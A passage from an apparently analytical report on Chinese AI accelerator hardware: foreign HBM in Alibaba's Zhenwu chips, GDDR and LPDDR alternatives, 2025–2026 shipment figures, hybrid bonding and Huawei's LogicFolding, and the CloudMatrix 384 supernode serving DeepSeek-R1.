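| Moore Threads MTT S5000 | SMIC | 80 GB | 1.6 | 1,000 (FP8) | company, TrendForce |
| MetaX C500 | TSMC | 64 GB HBM2E | 1.8 | 280 (FP16) | company, *Intelligence Portal* |
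| Biren BR100 | TSMC | 64 GB HBM2E | 1.6 | 1,024 (BF16) | company, SiliconANGLE |

Baidu launched the Kunlun M100 and M300 in November 2025, according to ChoZan's *China AI Chips*. Biren listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Caixin Global (2026) reports that the company will spend 85% of the proceeds on research and development, mainly for a new chip called the BR20X.

### Foreign HBM and Alibaba's M890

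T-Head's Zhenwu 810E, launched in January 2026, has 96 GB of HBM2E, the same generation that Huawei stockpiled for the 910C. Industry insiders cited by TechNode (2026) put its performance close to that of Nvidia's H20.

The M890 followed in May with 144 GB of HBM3. CXMT was still struggling to make HBM3 reliably a month later, so the first M890s almost certainly used foreign memory from stock or the grey market. The 800 GB/s bandwidth given in TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance* is the speed of the links between chips, not of the memory. Six 24 GB stacks would provide the 144 GB and, at HBM3's maximum speed, 4.9 TB/s of bandwidth. The chip could then read the 70 GB model from the earlier examples in 14 ms, compared with 21 ms for an H100. Its arithmetic is only about 60% as fast as the H100's, so it should do better at decode than at prefill. The Next Web's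 *Alibaba unveils the Zhenwu M890 as China’s NVIDIA alternative push hardens* also places it in the H100's generation, well behind Blackwell.

Most of Alibaba's evidence for the M890 comes from large linked systems. According to TechRadar, a switch chip designed by T-Head connects 64 M890s, compared with 16 chips for the 810E. The 64 chips have 9.2 TB of memory. A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would leave about 7 TB of that for KV caches. Sixteen 810Es have 1.5 TB, too little for the weights alone.

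Alibaba says the M890 system commercially serves two models with more than 2 trillion weights each, its own Qwen3.8-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and could "on paper" run a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion. That larger model would need 10 TB at one byte per weight, which is more memory than 64 chips have, but only 5 TB at half a byte. Commercial use is better evidence than a specification sheet that the system can run large models, but it doesn't show how fast or cheaply it runs them.

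T-Head's software still seems to leave much of the hardware's speed unused. In a test that TrendForce describes, the model Qwen3.7-Max spent about 35 hours rewriting an inference program for the M890 and made it, on average, ten times as fast as a reference version, which may have been slow to begin with.

Alibaba opened the M890 system to cloud customers in August, starting at its site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia (TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud Makes Its M890 AI Supernode Available in China*, 2026). Another site in Shaoguan, built with China Telecom, has 10,000 Zhenwu chips and should grow to 100,000, according to Quartz (2026).

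The next chip, the V900, has 216 GB of memory and 1,200 GB/s links. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the most powerful AI chip in China and three times as fast as the M890 (*Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip*, 2026). Three times the M890's FP16 speed would be 1,800 TFLOPS, nearly twice the H100's. But Downing (2026) notes in *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* that Alibaba gave no figure for arithmetic speed, and the comparison may include gains from using FP8 or FP4.

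T-Head plans mass production in the first quarter of 2027, two quarters earlier than it had announced in May. Memory could delay production. Six 12-layer HBM3E stacks would hold 216 GB, but CXMT may not be able to supply them. Nine eight-layer stacks would hold the same amount but take up more room around the logic dies.

T-Head has probably used more foreign HBM than the stockpile estimates allow for. It had shipped 560,000 Zhenwu chips by 20 May 2026, nearly all of them before the M890. At 96 GB each, they would need about 3.4 million 16 GB stacks, more than the 2.6 million left for all companies other than Huawei combined. Huawei's share may have been smaller than 80%, T-Head may have bought memory that the estimates missed, or some of the chips may have had less than 96 GB.

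HBM suits every kind of work, including training and decode for large models, so designers who can get it have little reason to use other memory.

### Graphics memory and LPDDR

Graphics memory (GDDR), the kind used on gaming cards, is a legal alternative to HBM. A GDDR6 chip has 32 data pins that typically run at 16 gigabits per second each, for a total of 64 GB/s. That is slightly more than an LPDDR5 module and about a thirteenth of an HBM3 stack. GDDR chips sit on the circuit board around the processor, so the accelerator doesn't need an interposer. Each package covers about 168 mm², so its bandwidth density is about 0.4 GB/s per mm², far below the American limit of 2.

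The MTT S4000 from Moore Threads, a company founded by former Nvidia executives, has 48 GB of GDDR6. Its 384 data pins give it a bandwidth of 768 GB/s, and it can perform 200 trillion INT8 operations per second. Cambricon's older MLU370-X8 has 48 GB of LPDDR5 with a bandwidth of 614 GB/s, and can perform 256 trillion INT8 operations per second. The 70 GB model needs two of either card. The figures in the table are for weights split evenly between the two cards and exclude communication time.

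| System | Memory type | Prefill of 2,000 tokens | Decode of one token, one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two MTT S4000s | GDDR6 | 700 ms | 46 ms |
| Two MLU370-X8s | LPDDR5 | 547 ms | 57 ms |
| One Ascend 950PR | probably LPDDR | 280 ms | 44 ms |
| One Zhenwu M890 (FP16 arithmetic) | HBM3 | 467 ms | 14 ms |
| One Nvidia H100 | HBM3 | 141 ms | 21 ms |

The two S4000s would produce about 22 tokens per second for one user, which is fast enough for someone reading along. Memory capacity is a bigger problem, because loading the weights leaves only 26 GB. That is enough for four conversations of 32,768 tokens, so an operator can't serve many users with each read of the weights. Adding cards would provide more memory and bandwidth. Eight S4000s have a combined 6.1 TB/s, almost twice the H100's bandwidth, but they would have to exchange results in every layer, and delays on the links would reduce the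 gain.

GDDR works better for models that fit on one card than for larger ones. An S4000 could read all the weights of a 14-billion-weight model, stored at 8 bits each, in 18 ms, which would allow up to 55 tokens per second. Image recognition and recommendation models also suit such cards. Training a large model on them would be impractical. At 16 bytes per weight, even a 14-billion-weight model needs 224 GB before activations, which would require five S4000s.

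LPDDR suits much the same work as GDDR. It is slower per pin, but CXMT makes it in large volumes, whereas Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all GDDR. A Chinese designer that switches from HBM to GDDR can import its memory legally but still depends on foreign suppliers. It also has to compete with Nvidia's RTX Pro cards, which use GDDR too.

Both companies chose faster memory for their later chips. Cambricon's current Siyuan chips use HBM. Moore Threads' S5000, the chip it promotes for training, has 80 GB of memory and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, which would fit five 16 GB stacks of HBM2E much better than GDDR6. The company plans a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with JD Cloud, according to a *Global Times* report linked from Zhang (2026), *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip*.

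CXMT's HBM3E, which T-Head and Cambricon are testing, could eventually replace the foreign stacks without a move to slower memory.

### Shipments in 2025 and 2026

The market research firm IDC counts accelerators shipped in China. Its figures for 2025 come from The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* and Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives unit numbers only for Nvidia and Huawei. The other companies' unit numbers are calculated from their rounded market shares and the total of 2.008 million units in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026).

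| Company | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 |
| T-Head | 265,000 | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | about 83,000 | about 60,000 |
| MetaX | about 66,000 | – |
| Iluvatar CoreX | about 50,000 | – |

Cambricon shipped almost as many accelerators in six months as in all of 2025. T-Head's rate of shipments barely changed, perhaps because it was moving from the 810E to the M890. Digitimes forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, more than half of them from Huawei. These figures are a poor measure of computing power because a small inference card and an M890 each count as one unit.

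Most of the demand for these chips comes from inference. In *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, Shen (2026) wrote in June that Chinese companies widely used domestic chips to run models, but that none of the country's top models was known to have been pre-trained on them. Pre-training is the first and most demanding stage of training.

### Competition for wafers and memory

Cambricon's plans show how tight supply is. It reportedly aims to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its Siyuan 590 and 690 chips (Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*). To reach that target, it would need to ship 400,000 in the second half of the year, four times as many as in the first.

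J.P. Morgan's 2025 forecasts, which Tom's Hardware reports, help to test that target. They count dies of about 700 mm².

| Large dies from Chinese factories | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For Huawei | 600,000–650,000 | 800,000–850,000 |
| For Cambricon | 25,000–30,000 | 300,000–350,000 |

These quantities would be enough for the 590s and 690s, and would raise Cambricon's share of the two companies' supply from about 4% to 28%. But J.P. Morgan also estimated that SMIC needs six months to process a wafer, and that packaging and assembly take two more. Chips from wafers started after April would therefore not be ready by the end of the year.

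Cambricon's revenue also suggests a supply limit. *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges* (Li, 2026) reports first-half revenue of 6 billion yuan, up 108% from a year earlier. leonliao, a newsletter on China's economy, puts first-quarter revenue at 2.885 billion yuan, so second-quarter revenue was only about 8% higher than in the first.

SMIC's newer processes offer little relief because their yields are around 20%, by TrendForce's estimate. Huawei may still free some N+2 capacity for its rivals as it moves to N+3 for the Ascend 950, but it would free less if the two processes share machines, since N+3 needs more steps per wafer. Tom's Hardware cites projections that SMIC's advanced capacity will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

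More wafers would not solve the memory shortage. Morgan Stanley's forecast implies that CXMT will make about 6.4 million HBM stacks in 2027. T-Head would need about 1.7 million stacks to make 280,000 chips a year with six stacks each. Cambricon would need 1.8 million to make 300,000 large chips, also with six each. That would leave 2.9 million stacks, enough for about 365,000 of Huawei's 960DTs at eight stacks each, before any packaging losses.

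*Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT has signed long-term supply agreements with several major customers, but doesn't name the customers or say whether the agreements cover HBM. Huawei has the advantage of size, and T-Head can count on orders from its parent, Alibaba. Cambricon has no such parent, but leonliao argues that its independence helps it sell to internet companies that would rather not buy from a rival such as Alibaba.

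Cambricon would have difficulty buying HBM on the grey market at current prices. Its first-half revenue works out to roughly $8,900 per accelerator, only slightly more than the price of two smuggled HBM3E stacks.

Dongfang Suanxin, a Shanghai start-up, hopes to avoid both shortages with an accelerator designed for an older 14 nm process and no HBM. The company claims the chip has more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's H200, as Read (2026) reports in *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip*.

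## Stacking memory and logic with hybrid bonding

An accelerator without HBM can still have high bandwidth if its memory sits directly on top of the logic. Hybrid bonding makes this possible by joining two dies copper pad to copper pad, without solder. Huawei uses it to stack two layers of logic in a phone chip and plans to present a custom HBM built the same way. Huawei doesn't expect to stack logic in an Ascend chip until about 2030.

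### How hybrid bonding works

Most stacked chips, including HBM, connect their layers with microbumps, small balls of solder usually tens of micrometres (µm) apart. Solder spreads as it melts, so bumps any closer together could touch. Hybrid bonding avoids this problem. Tingbo He (2026), in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, compares it to welding. Machines align two very flat wafers, press them together and heat them slowly. The oxide on the two surfaces fuses into one insulating layer, and the copper pads expand towards each other until they form continuous metal.

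The number of connections depends on the square of their spacing:

connections per mm² = (1,000 ÷ spacing in µm)²

| Spacing (µm) | Connections per mm² | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 625 | solder microbumps |
| 10 | 10,000 | some of the most advanced stacked logic chips on sale |
| 3 | 111,000 | Alibaba's 2022 prototype |
| 1.5 | 444,000 | Huawei's 2026 phone chip |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | Huawei's 2027 phone chip |
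| 0.72 | 1,930,000 | Huawei's target for 2029 |

Short copper connections also save energy. *M3D-FLOW* (2026), a design study of memory stacked on logic, gives 0.3 to 0.88 picojoules per bit. At those rates, moving data at the 4 TB/s memory bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 950DT would take between 10 and 28 W.

Manufacturers can bond two whole wafers and then cut them into dies, or place dies one at a time on a wafer. Wafer-to-wafer bonding is more precise because it builds on factory equipment that aligns patterns to within a few nanometres. Placing single dies is accurate only to about a micrometre. But wafer-to-wafer bonding requires both wafers to have dies of the same size, and a faulty die on one wafer ruins the good die bonded to it. With die-to-wafer bonding, manufacturers can test the dies first and use only those that work.

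### Why edges limit bandwidth

In a flat package, HBM connects along the edges of the logic die. A die twice as wide has four times the area, and so about four times the arithmetic speed, but only twice as much edge for memory connections. It then has to perform twice as many operations on each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. Tingbo He (2026), in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, calls this the N²-versus-N dilemma, where N is the width of the die. Power supply lines and links to other chips face the same limit.

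Memory bonded to the face of the die avoids the limit set by the die's edge, because the number of connections then grows with the area too. But the edge limit can be raised. HBM4 doubled the width of each stack's interface, and designers can divide the logic among several smaller dies, which have more edge in total.

Capacity is a harder problem for face-to-face memory. Each layer of an eight-layer HBM3E stack holds about 3 GB in roughly 112 mm². At that density, one layer of DRAM covering the Ascend 950's 800 mm² of logic would hold about 21 GB. Matching the 950DT's 144 GB would take seven layers.

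### DRAM on older logic

Alibaba's research arm and the Xi'an memory company UniIC built a chip of this kind in 2022. *184QPS/W 64Mb/mm2 3D Logic-to-DRAM Hybrid Bonding* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a 25 nm DRAM die bonded to a 55 nm logic die, both made on processes that were already old. Each die measured 602 mm². The DRAM held 4.5 GB and had a total bandwidth of 1.38 TB/s, or 307 GB/s per gigabyte, compared with 28 GB/s per gigabyte on the 950DT.

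Sixteen of these chips could hold the 70 GB model from the earlier examples and read all its weights in about 3 ms, while a 950DT needs 17.5 ms. They would use 9,600 mm² of logic silicon and 9,600 mm² of DRAM. That is about seven times as much logic silicon as an Ascend 910C uses.

The prototype did far less than this. Its two processing engines covered 13 mm² and used only a ninth of the memory, with a bandwidth of 154 GB/s. The neural-network engine performed 0.6 trillion INT8 operations per second, about 1/2,500 of the 910C's speed. On a recommendation task, Niu and colleagues measured 401 queries per second, against a theoretical 512. The prototype was almost ten times as fast as an Intel server processor and 317 times as energy-efficient, but they didn't test it against a GPU.

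Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip technology company MonolithIC 3D, looked for commercial uses of the method and found a possible one in a TechInsights teardown of a device from Jasminer, a maker of cryptocurrency miners. Mining some cryptocurrencies takes a lot of memory bandwidth but less memory capacity than a large language model needs.

In a November 2025 speech, Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and a leader of China's semiconductor industry association, proposed building AI chips this way, by bonding 18 nm DRAM to 14 nm logic, both made in China. Wei predicted performance comparable to Nvidia's 4 nm GPUs. According to Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*, a translation of the speech, Wei also expected a very large computing centre built from these chips to use 85% less energy than a conventional one and cost 57% as much.

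The published figures support only part of this. TrendForce's *China Claims New Architecture Using 14nm Logic and 18nm DRAM Could Match* (2025) relays a Chinese report that the design reaches 120 TFLOPS and 2 TFLOPS per watt, and that Wei said it surpassed Nvidia's A100, but the A100 reaches 312 TFLOPS. At the reported efficiency, Wei's chip would draw 60 W. If the 120 TFLOPS refers to FP16, eight of them would roughly match an H100's FP16 speed at 480 W instead of 700 W. That would save about 30% of the energy, so most of the 85% saving would have to come from elsewhere, such as moving less data. The computing centre Wei described, at 10²¹ operations per second, would need more than 8 million of these chips.

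Neither account includes measurements from a working chip. Dongfang Suanxin's 14 nm accelerator may use a similar design, because bonded DRAM is one of the few ways to exceed the H200's bandwidth without HBM.

### Huawei's custom HBM

Huawei is due to present its own HBM on 16 February 2027 at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), where the Alibaba prototype also appeared. IT之家's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026) reproduces the presentation's title from the draft programme, which gives little else. The memory has 64 channels, 4,096 data pins, built-in memory controllers and five layers bonded wafer to wafer.

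HBM4 has 32 channels and 2,048 pins, as すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026) notes. Both designs therefore have 64 pins per channel, and Huawei has doubled the number of channels. The programme doesn't give a speed per pin, but the interface formula shows what the extra width could provide:

| Rate per pin (Gb/s) | 1,024 pins, as in HBM3 (GB/s) | 2,048 pins, as in HBM4 (GB/s) | 4,096 pins, Huawei's design (GB/s) |
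|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 3.6 | 461 | 922 | 1,843 |
| 6.4 | 819 | 1,638 | 3,277 |
| 8.0 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |

Huawei's stack would have 90% of the bandwidth of HBM4 while running at 3.6 gigabits per second, the speed of HBM2E. The lower speed would help a manufacturer such as CXMT, whose HBM3E samples reportedly fall short of the standard speed. The DRAM cells would still have to deliver enough data in parallel to use the full width of the wider interface.

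Moving memory controllers from the processor into the memory stack leaves more room on the processor for arithmetic. Nvidia is developing a similar base die for its own HBM and claims it will free up 25% more area on the compute die, according to Epoch AI.

A five-layer stack may not hold enough data. If the controllers occupy one layer and the other four hold 3 GB each, the stack holds only 12 GB. The Ascend 960DT, with 288 GB, would need 24 such stacks instead of eight 12-layer HBM3E stacks. Larger or denser DRAM dies would reduce that number.

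Yield could be a problem too, because the manufacturer can't pick out good dies before bonding whole wafers. At the 35% die yield estimated for CXMT's HBM3, only 1.5% of stacks would have four working DRAM dies, compared with 52% at an 85% yield. Spare circuits can rescue some faulty dies, but bonding causes further losses. 王 (2026) points out in *华为定制HBM方案曝光* that the surfaces must be extremely flat and well aligned, and that each added layer makes yields harder to control.

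Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026) reports that even SK Hynix will keep its solder-based method for now and wait until HBM5 to adopt hybrid bonding.

ISSCC papers usually describe working silicon, so Huawei probably has a prototype. The listing doesn't show who made the DRAM, how many stacks worked or whether any factory can produce them in volume. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, leaves unclear how close the design was to commercial production. 王 found no clear link between the design and the memory planned for Ascend chips. Alibaba's accelerators still used conventional HBM four years after its ISSCC paper, which is another reason for caution.

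### LogicFolding in a phone chip

Huawei has gone further with stacked logic, which it calls LogicFolding. A chip's clock can run only as fast as its slowest signal path allows, and long wires slow signals. LogicFolding spreads a circuit over two layers, so some signals take a short vertical route instead of crossing the die.

The method needs bonds that are very close together. If they are much sparser than the wires they join, signals have to travel sideways to reach one, which lengthens the path again. Tingbo He recommends a bond spacing no more than three times that of the wires in the chip's top layer, which is 0.72 µm. The Kirin 2026 phone chip has a bond spacing of 1.5 µm, about twice the wire spacing. It has 50 million bonds, of which 10–15% carry signals.

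Huawei compared the chip with its flat predecessor, the Kirin 9030 Pro, which is made on the same process. Transistor density rose by 54%, from 155 to 238 million per mm², maximum clock speed rose by 13%, and the main processor core used 41% less power. The speed and power gains don't occur together. According to the revised paper, translated in ZeR0's *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文* (2026), Huawei measured the higher clock speed at 1.1 volts and the lower power at equal performance. Huawei reduced the voltage to 0.9 volts for the power test, according to 经济观察报's *华为更新韬定律论文，首次详细公开逻辑折叠工艺参数* (2026).

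Lower voltage explains most of the power saving. The power a circuit uses for computing follows this formula:

power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Cutting the voltage from 1.1 V to 0.9 V reduces power by 33%. The core also matched its predecessor's benchmark score at a 9% lower clock speed, which brings the total reduction to 39%. Shorter wires therefore have only a small direct effect on capacitance, but they also allowed the core to do the same work at a lower voltage.

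The density figure includes the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. The folded core's footprint is 37.5% smaller than the flat version's, but if the core fills both layers, it uses 25% more silicon in total.

Huawei's results for the NPU, the part of the phone chip that runs AI models, are the most relevant to Ascend. The NPU's top speed rose from 29 to 70 trillion operations per second. At the old speed, power fell by 66% and power per mm² by 73%, which implies a footprint about 26% larger. Two full layers of that size contain 2.5 times as much silicon as before, for 2.4 times the speed. Huawei also replaced one large and two small NPU cores with four large ones, so folding alone didn't produce the gain. The new NPU uses much less energy per operation but doesn't get more speed from each square millimetre of wafer, which matters for Ascend because SMIC's advanced wafers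 are scarce.

All these measurements come from Huawei. 上海证券报's *华为何庭波再发韬定律论文，大咖系统解读* (2026) describes Chinese critics who accept the engineering but want more outside testing and doubt that the method differs much from existing 3D packaging. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the method a breakthrough for Huawei but no threat to TSMC, which has worked on stacking for almost ten years.

### Yield, heat and power in an accelerator

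Stacking worsens the yield problem of large dies, because bonding two untested dies squares the yield. The table extends Epoch AI's example of a 137 mm² phone processor to stacked pairs. The last column shows the result if the manufacturer could test every die before bonding and 95% of bonds succeeded.

| Area of each die (mm²) | Yield of one die | Yield of an untested pair | Overall yield with tested dies |
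|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 70% | 49% | 67% |
| 400 | 35% | 12% | 34% |
| 665 | 18% | 3% | 17% |
| 800 | 12% | 1.6% | 12% |

A pair of 800 mm² dies has twice as much silicon as one flat die, so this comparison is harsh. Folding an 800 mm² design into two 400 mm² layers gives a yield of 12% before any bonding losses, the same as making it flat. Testing the dies before bonding would help greatly, but LogicFolding uses wafer-to-wafer bonding, and half a circuit is hard to test by itself. Huawei reports a yield of almost 100% "with smart redundancy", but it lists this among the requirements for bonding, so the figure probably describes the connections and not finished chips. Switching off faulty cores could also save some stacks.

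Heat is a bigger problem for an accelerator than for a phone. A phone chip draws about 10 W, or 0.07 W per mm² on a 137 mm² die. An Ascend 910C draws an estimated 800 W over 1,331 mm² of logic, about eight times as much per mm². Stacking its two dies would double the power per mm² unless each die used less power, and heat from the lower die would have to escape through the upper one. In its revised paper, Huawei calls heat a key challenge and says its engineers deliberately avoided folding high-power circuits. That approach would leave few circuits to fold in an accelerator.

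Folding the phone chip's signal processor cut its power by 25% and its footprint by 40%, so its power per mm² rose by 24%. Tingbo He reports that power per mm² in the 2027 version is below the original level. Heat is a further problem when memory is bonded to logic, because DRAM cells lose their charge faster as they warm up and need refreshing more often.

The chip also has to receive enough current. At 0.8 volts, 800 W requires 1,000 amperes, and the power lost to resistance in the wires is proportional to the square of the current. Huawei will present a possible remedy at ISSCC, a 33-ampere voltage regulator stacked with the processor, which lets power travel most of the way at higher voltage and lower current. About 30 of these regulators would supply 1,000 amperes, and the paper's title claims a saving of 59 W for an AI processor system.

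Huawei plans to refine LogicFolding on three more generations of phone chips before using it in the Ascend 990 around 2030. Phone chips are well suited to refining the process because they are small, run cool and sell in the tens of millions. Stacking logic also adds computing capacity without adding chip edge for connecting memory, so an Ascend with stacked logic would need faster HBM or memory bonded to its face. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic two years earlier, in its Feynman generation, with much denser transistors.

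### Bonding tools under the export rules

China can still buy most of the machines for hybrid bonding, according to Epoch AI's review:

| Step | Main suppliers | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer-to-wafer bonding | EV Group | no |
| Die-to-wafer bonding | Besi, Applied Materials | no |
| Temporary bonding and alignment | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | no |
| Inspection of bonds | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | no |
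| Wafer thinning | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | limited |
| Etching of through-silicon vias | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam Research only |
| Filling of through-silicon vias | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | yes |

The export controls also don't cover the machines that polish wafers before bonding. Bonding doesn't need the newest lithography. Huawei achieved its 1.5 µm spacing with 40 nm tools.

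The controls matter more for taller stacks. Two layers can face each other and connect directly, but a third must send its signals through one of the others, which takes many more through-silicon vias. Huawei's five-layer HBM and its goal of matching the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031 therefore both depend more on restricted tools than its phone chip does. Huawei's target of 400 million transistors per mm² exceeds the 310 million that two full layers of its current process could hold, so it will need a third layer or denser layers.

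Chinese companies appear to be buying bonding equipment. China's share of revenue at Besi, a Dutch company, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, although Besi also sells other packaging machines. EV Group, whose wafer bonders matter more for LogicFolding, is private and doesn't publish its sales. Chinese toolmakers are also entering the market, and Naura introduced a hybrid bonder in March 2026.

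## Huawei's supernodes: linking hundreds or thousands of weaker chips

Until stacked logic reaches its Ascend chips, Huawei compensates for their slower speed mainly by connecting more of them. A scale-up domain is the set of chips that a system's fastest network connects, and a supernode is a very large scale-up domain sold as one machine. Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs, and its successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is designed to connect up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. According to Epoch AI, large systems are arguably where Huawei competes best with Nvidia.

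### CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's 72-GPU rack

A CloudMatrix 384 has 48 servers, each with eight 910C accelerators and four Kunpengs, Huawei's general-purpose processors. The servers fill 12 racks, and four more racks hold switches. Copper cables connect the chips within a rack, and optical fibre connects the racks. All 384 accelerators and 192 Kunpengs share a network called Unified Bus (UB), which lets any chip read or write another chip's memory directly.

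The system's switches limit it to 48 servers. Each server contains seven switch chips, and each of these has one link to each of 16 second-level switch chips in the separate racks. The second-level chips have 48 ports, one for each server. The links leaving a server have the same total capacity as the links inside it, so the network is non-blocking, meaning every chip can send data at full speed at the same time. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that sending data to another server instead of within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

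SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that the whole system draws about 559 kW, compared with 145 kW for an NVL72 with Nvidia's B200 GPUs. The other totals in the table follow from the specifications of the individual chips. One petaFLOPS (PFLOPS) is 1,000 TFLOPS. The last three columns give Huawei's figure as a percentage of Nvidia's.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 | Per chip | Per system | Per watt |
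|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP16 (PFLOPS) | 289 | 180 | 30% | 160% | 42% |
| Memory capacity (TB) | 49.2 | 13.8 | 67% | 356% | 92% |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 | 40% | 213% | 55% |
| Links, one way (TB/s) | 151 | 65 | 44% | 232% | 60% |

Huawei's system has more total arithmetic throughput and memory bandwidth than the NVL72 because it has 5.3 times as many chips. It needs about 2.4 times as much power for the same arithmetic and 1.8 times as much for the same memory bandwidth. The accelerators draw about 307 kW, at an estimated 800 W each, which leaves some 250 kW of the system's power for the Kunpeng CPUs, switches, optics and other equipment.

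Linking chips also does not save HBM. A CloudMatrix contains 3,072 HBM stacks, compared with 576 in an NVL72. Because Huawei's stacks are older and slower, it needs 2.5 times as many as Nvidia for each terabyte per second of bandwidth.

Nvidia's Rubin version of the NVL72 removes most of Huawei's lead. Its 72 GPUs have a combined memory bandwidth of 1,584 TB/s using Epoch AI's figure of 22 TB/s per GPU, or 1,382 TB/s using Nvidia's listed 19.2 TB/s. They also have more than twice the CloudMatrix's 8-bit computing throughput. Nvidia rates each GPU's links at 3.6 TB/s in both directions combined, about 4.6 times the speed of a 910C's. Huawei's older CloudMatrix still has more memory, with 49.2 TB against 20.7 TB.

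### One expert per die

In June 2025, engineers from Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that hosts AI models, described how they ran DeepSeek-R1 on a CloudMatrix. The model has 671 billion weights. In 58 of its 61 layers, a router sends each token to eight of 256 experts. At one byte per weight, the experts take up about 654 GB.

The engineers assigned 160 chips, or 320 dies, to decode and placed one expert from each layer on each die. Of the 320 dies, 256 held the different experts, 32 held extra copies to balance the load, and 32 held copies of a shared expert that processes every token. This arrangement is called EP320, for expert parallelism across 320 dies, and is a form of wide expert parallelism.

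Spreading the experts across more dies gives each die fewer weights to read. A die with one expert per layer has about 2.6 GB of expert weights across all 58 layers, which it can read in 1.6 ms. With nine experts per layer, it would need about 14 ms.

Each expert also receives tokens from many more users. The system served 96 users per chip, or 15,360 in all, and processed two tokens per user in each pass. With eight experts per token and 288 expert copies, each copy received about 850 tokens. The engineers split the batch in half so that the chips could compute on one half while exchanging data for the other. Each half still gives about 850 operations per byte, more than the 470 a 910C needs for its expert layers to stop being bandwidth-bound.

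Wide expert parallelism does not shrink the KV cache, which grows with every user, but DeepSeek-R1's attention mechanism compresses the cache by up to 93%.

The method also creates a lot of traffic. In every layer, each die sends its tokens to the dies with the right experts ("dispatch") and then collects the results ("combine"). Each token takes up 7.5 KB when sent, in 8-bit form, and 14 KB when returned. The dies write directly into memory that other dies have reserved for them, which avoids the delay of starting a conventional transfer. This reserved memory takes up about 645 MB per die.

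With 256 dies, dispatch took 152 microseconds and combine took 149. DeepSeek's software took 194 and 360 microseconds on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links for the Chinese market. The H800s were in eight-GPU servers connected by an ordinary data-centre network, so the test shows an advantage for UB over that kind of cluster, but not over an NVL72.

### Pooled memory and separate stages

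The CloudMatrix combines the DRAM of its Kunpeng processors into a pool that every accelerator can access. Export rules do not restrict this kind of memory. The pool stores KV caches from earlier requests, so the system does not have to process the same long prompt again when a user asks a follow-up question.

For a 32,768-token conversation with the dense 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples, a 910C would need about three seconds to recompute the cache but could fetch all 5.4 GB in 14 ms at the full speed of its links. In the DeepSeek-R1 tests, prefill throughput rose 2.28-fold when the pool already held the cache for 90% of each prompt, and users waited 59% less for the first token. Fetching the caches over the data centre's ordinary network instead of UB cut that throughput by up to a third.

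The pool can also hold one copy of a model for several groups of chips to share. The engineers estimate that loading eight copies of DeepSeek-R1 from cloud storage would take about 43 minutes without the pool and just over five minutes with it.

The memory pool does not replace HBM during decode. A 910C's links supply 392 GB/s, about an eighth of the chip's HBM bandwidth, so fetching KV caches from the pool for every token would slow the chip badly. The pool is useful for data that a chip needs once per request.

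Prefill, decode and caching run as separate groups that operators can resize. Each prefill group has 16 chips. Because all chips reach the pool at about the same speed, the scheduler can send a request to any free prefill group, wherever the user's earlier cache is stored. The finished cache then goes to the decode chips over a second network, so it does not hold up the traffic between experts.

### Speed on DeepSeek-R1

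The test used 256 of the system's 384 accelerators, 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. With 4,096 tokens of context, each decode chip produced 1,943 tokens per second, and each user received a token every 49.4 ms. The paper's headline measure is decode speed per TFLOPS, on which Huawei beats every Nvidia result the paper cites. But decode speed often depends more on memory bandwidth than on compute, and dividing by bandwidth instead changes the ranking. The last column assumes 3.2 TB/s for the 910C and 3.35 TB/s for the H100 and H800.

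| System | Time per token (ms) | Tokens/s per chip | Per TFLOPS | Per TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 49.4 | 1,943 | 1.29 | 607 |
| DeepSeek on H800, in production | about 50 | 1,850 | 0.93 | 552 |
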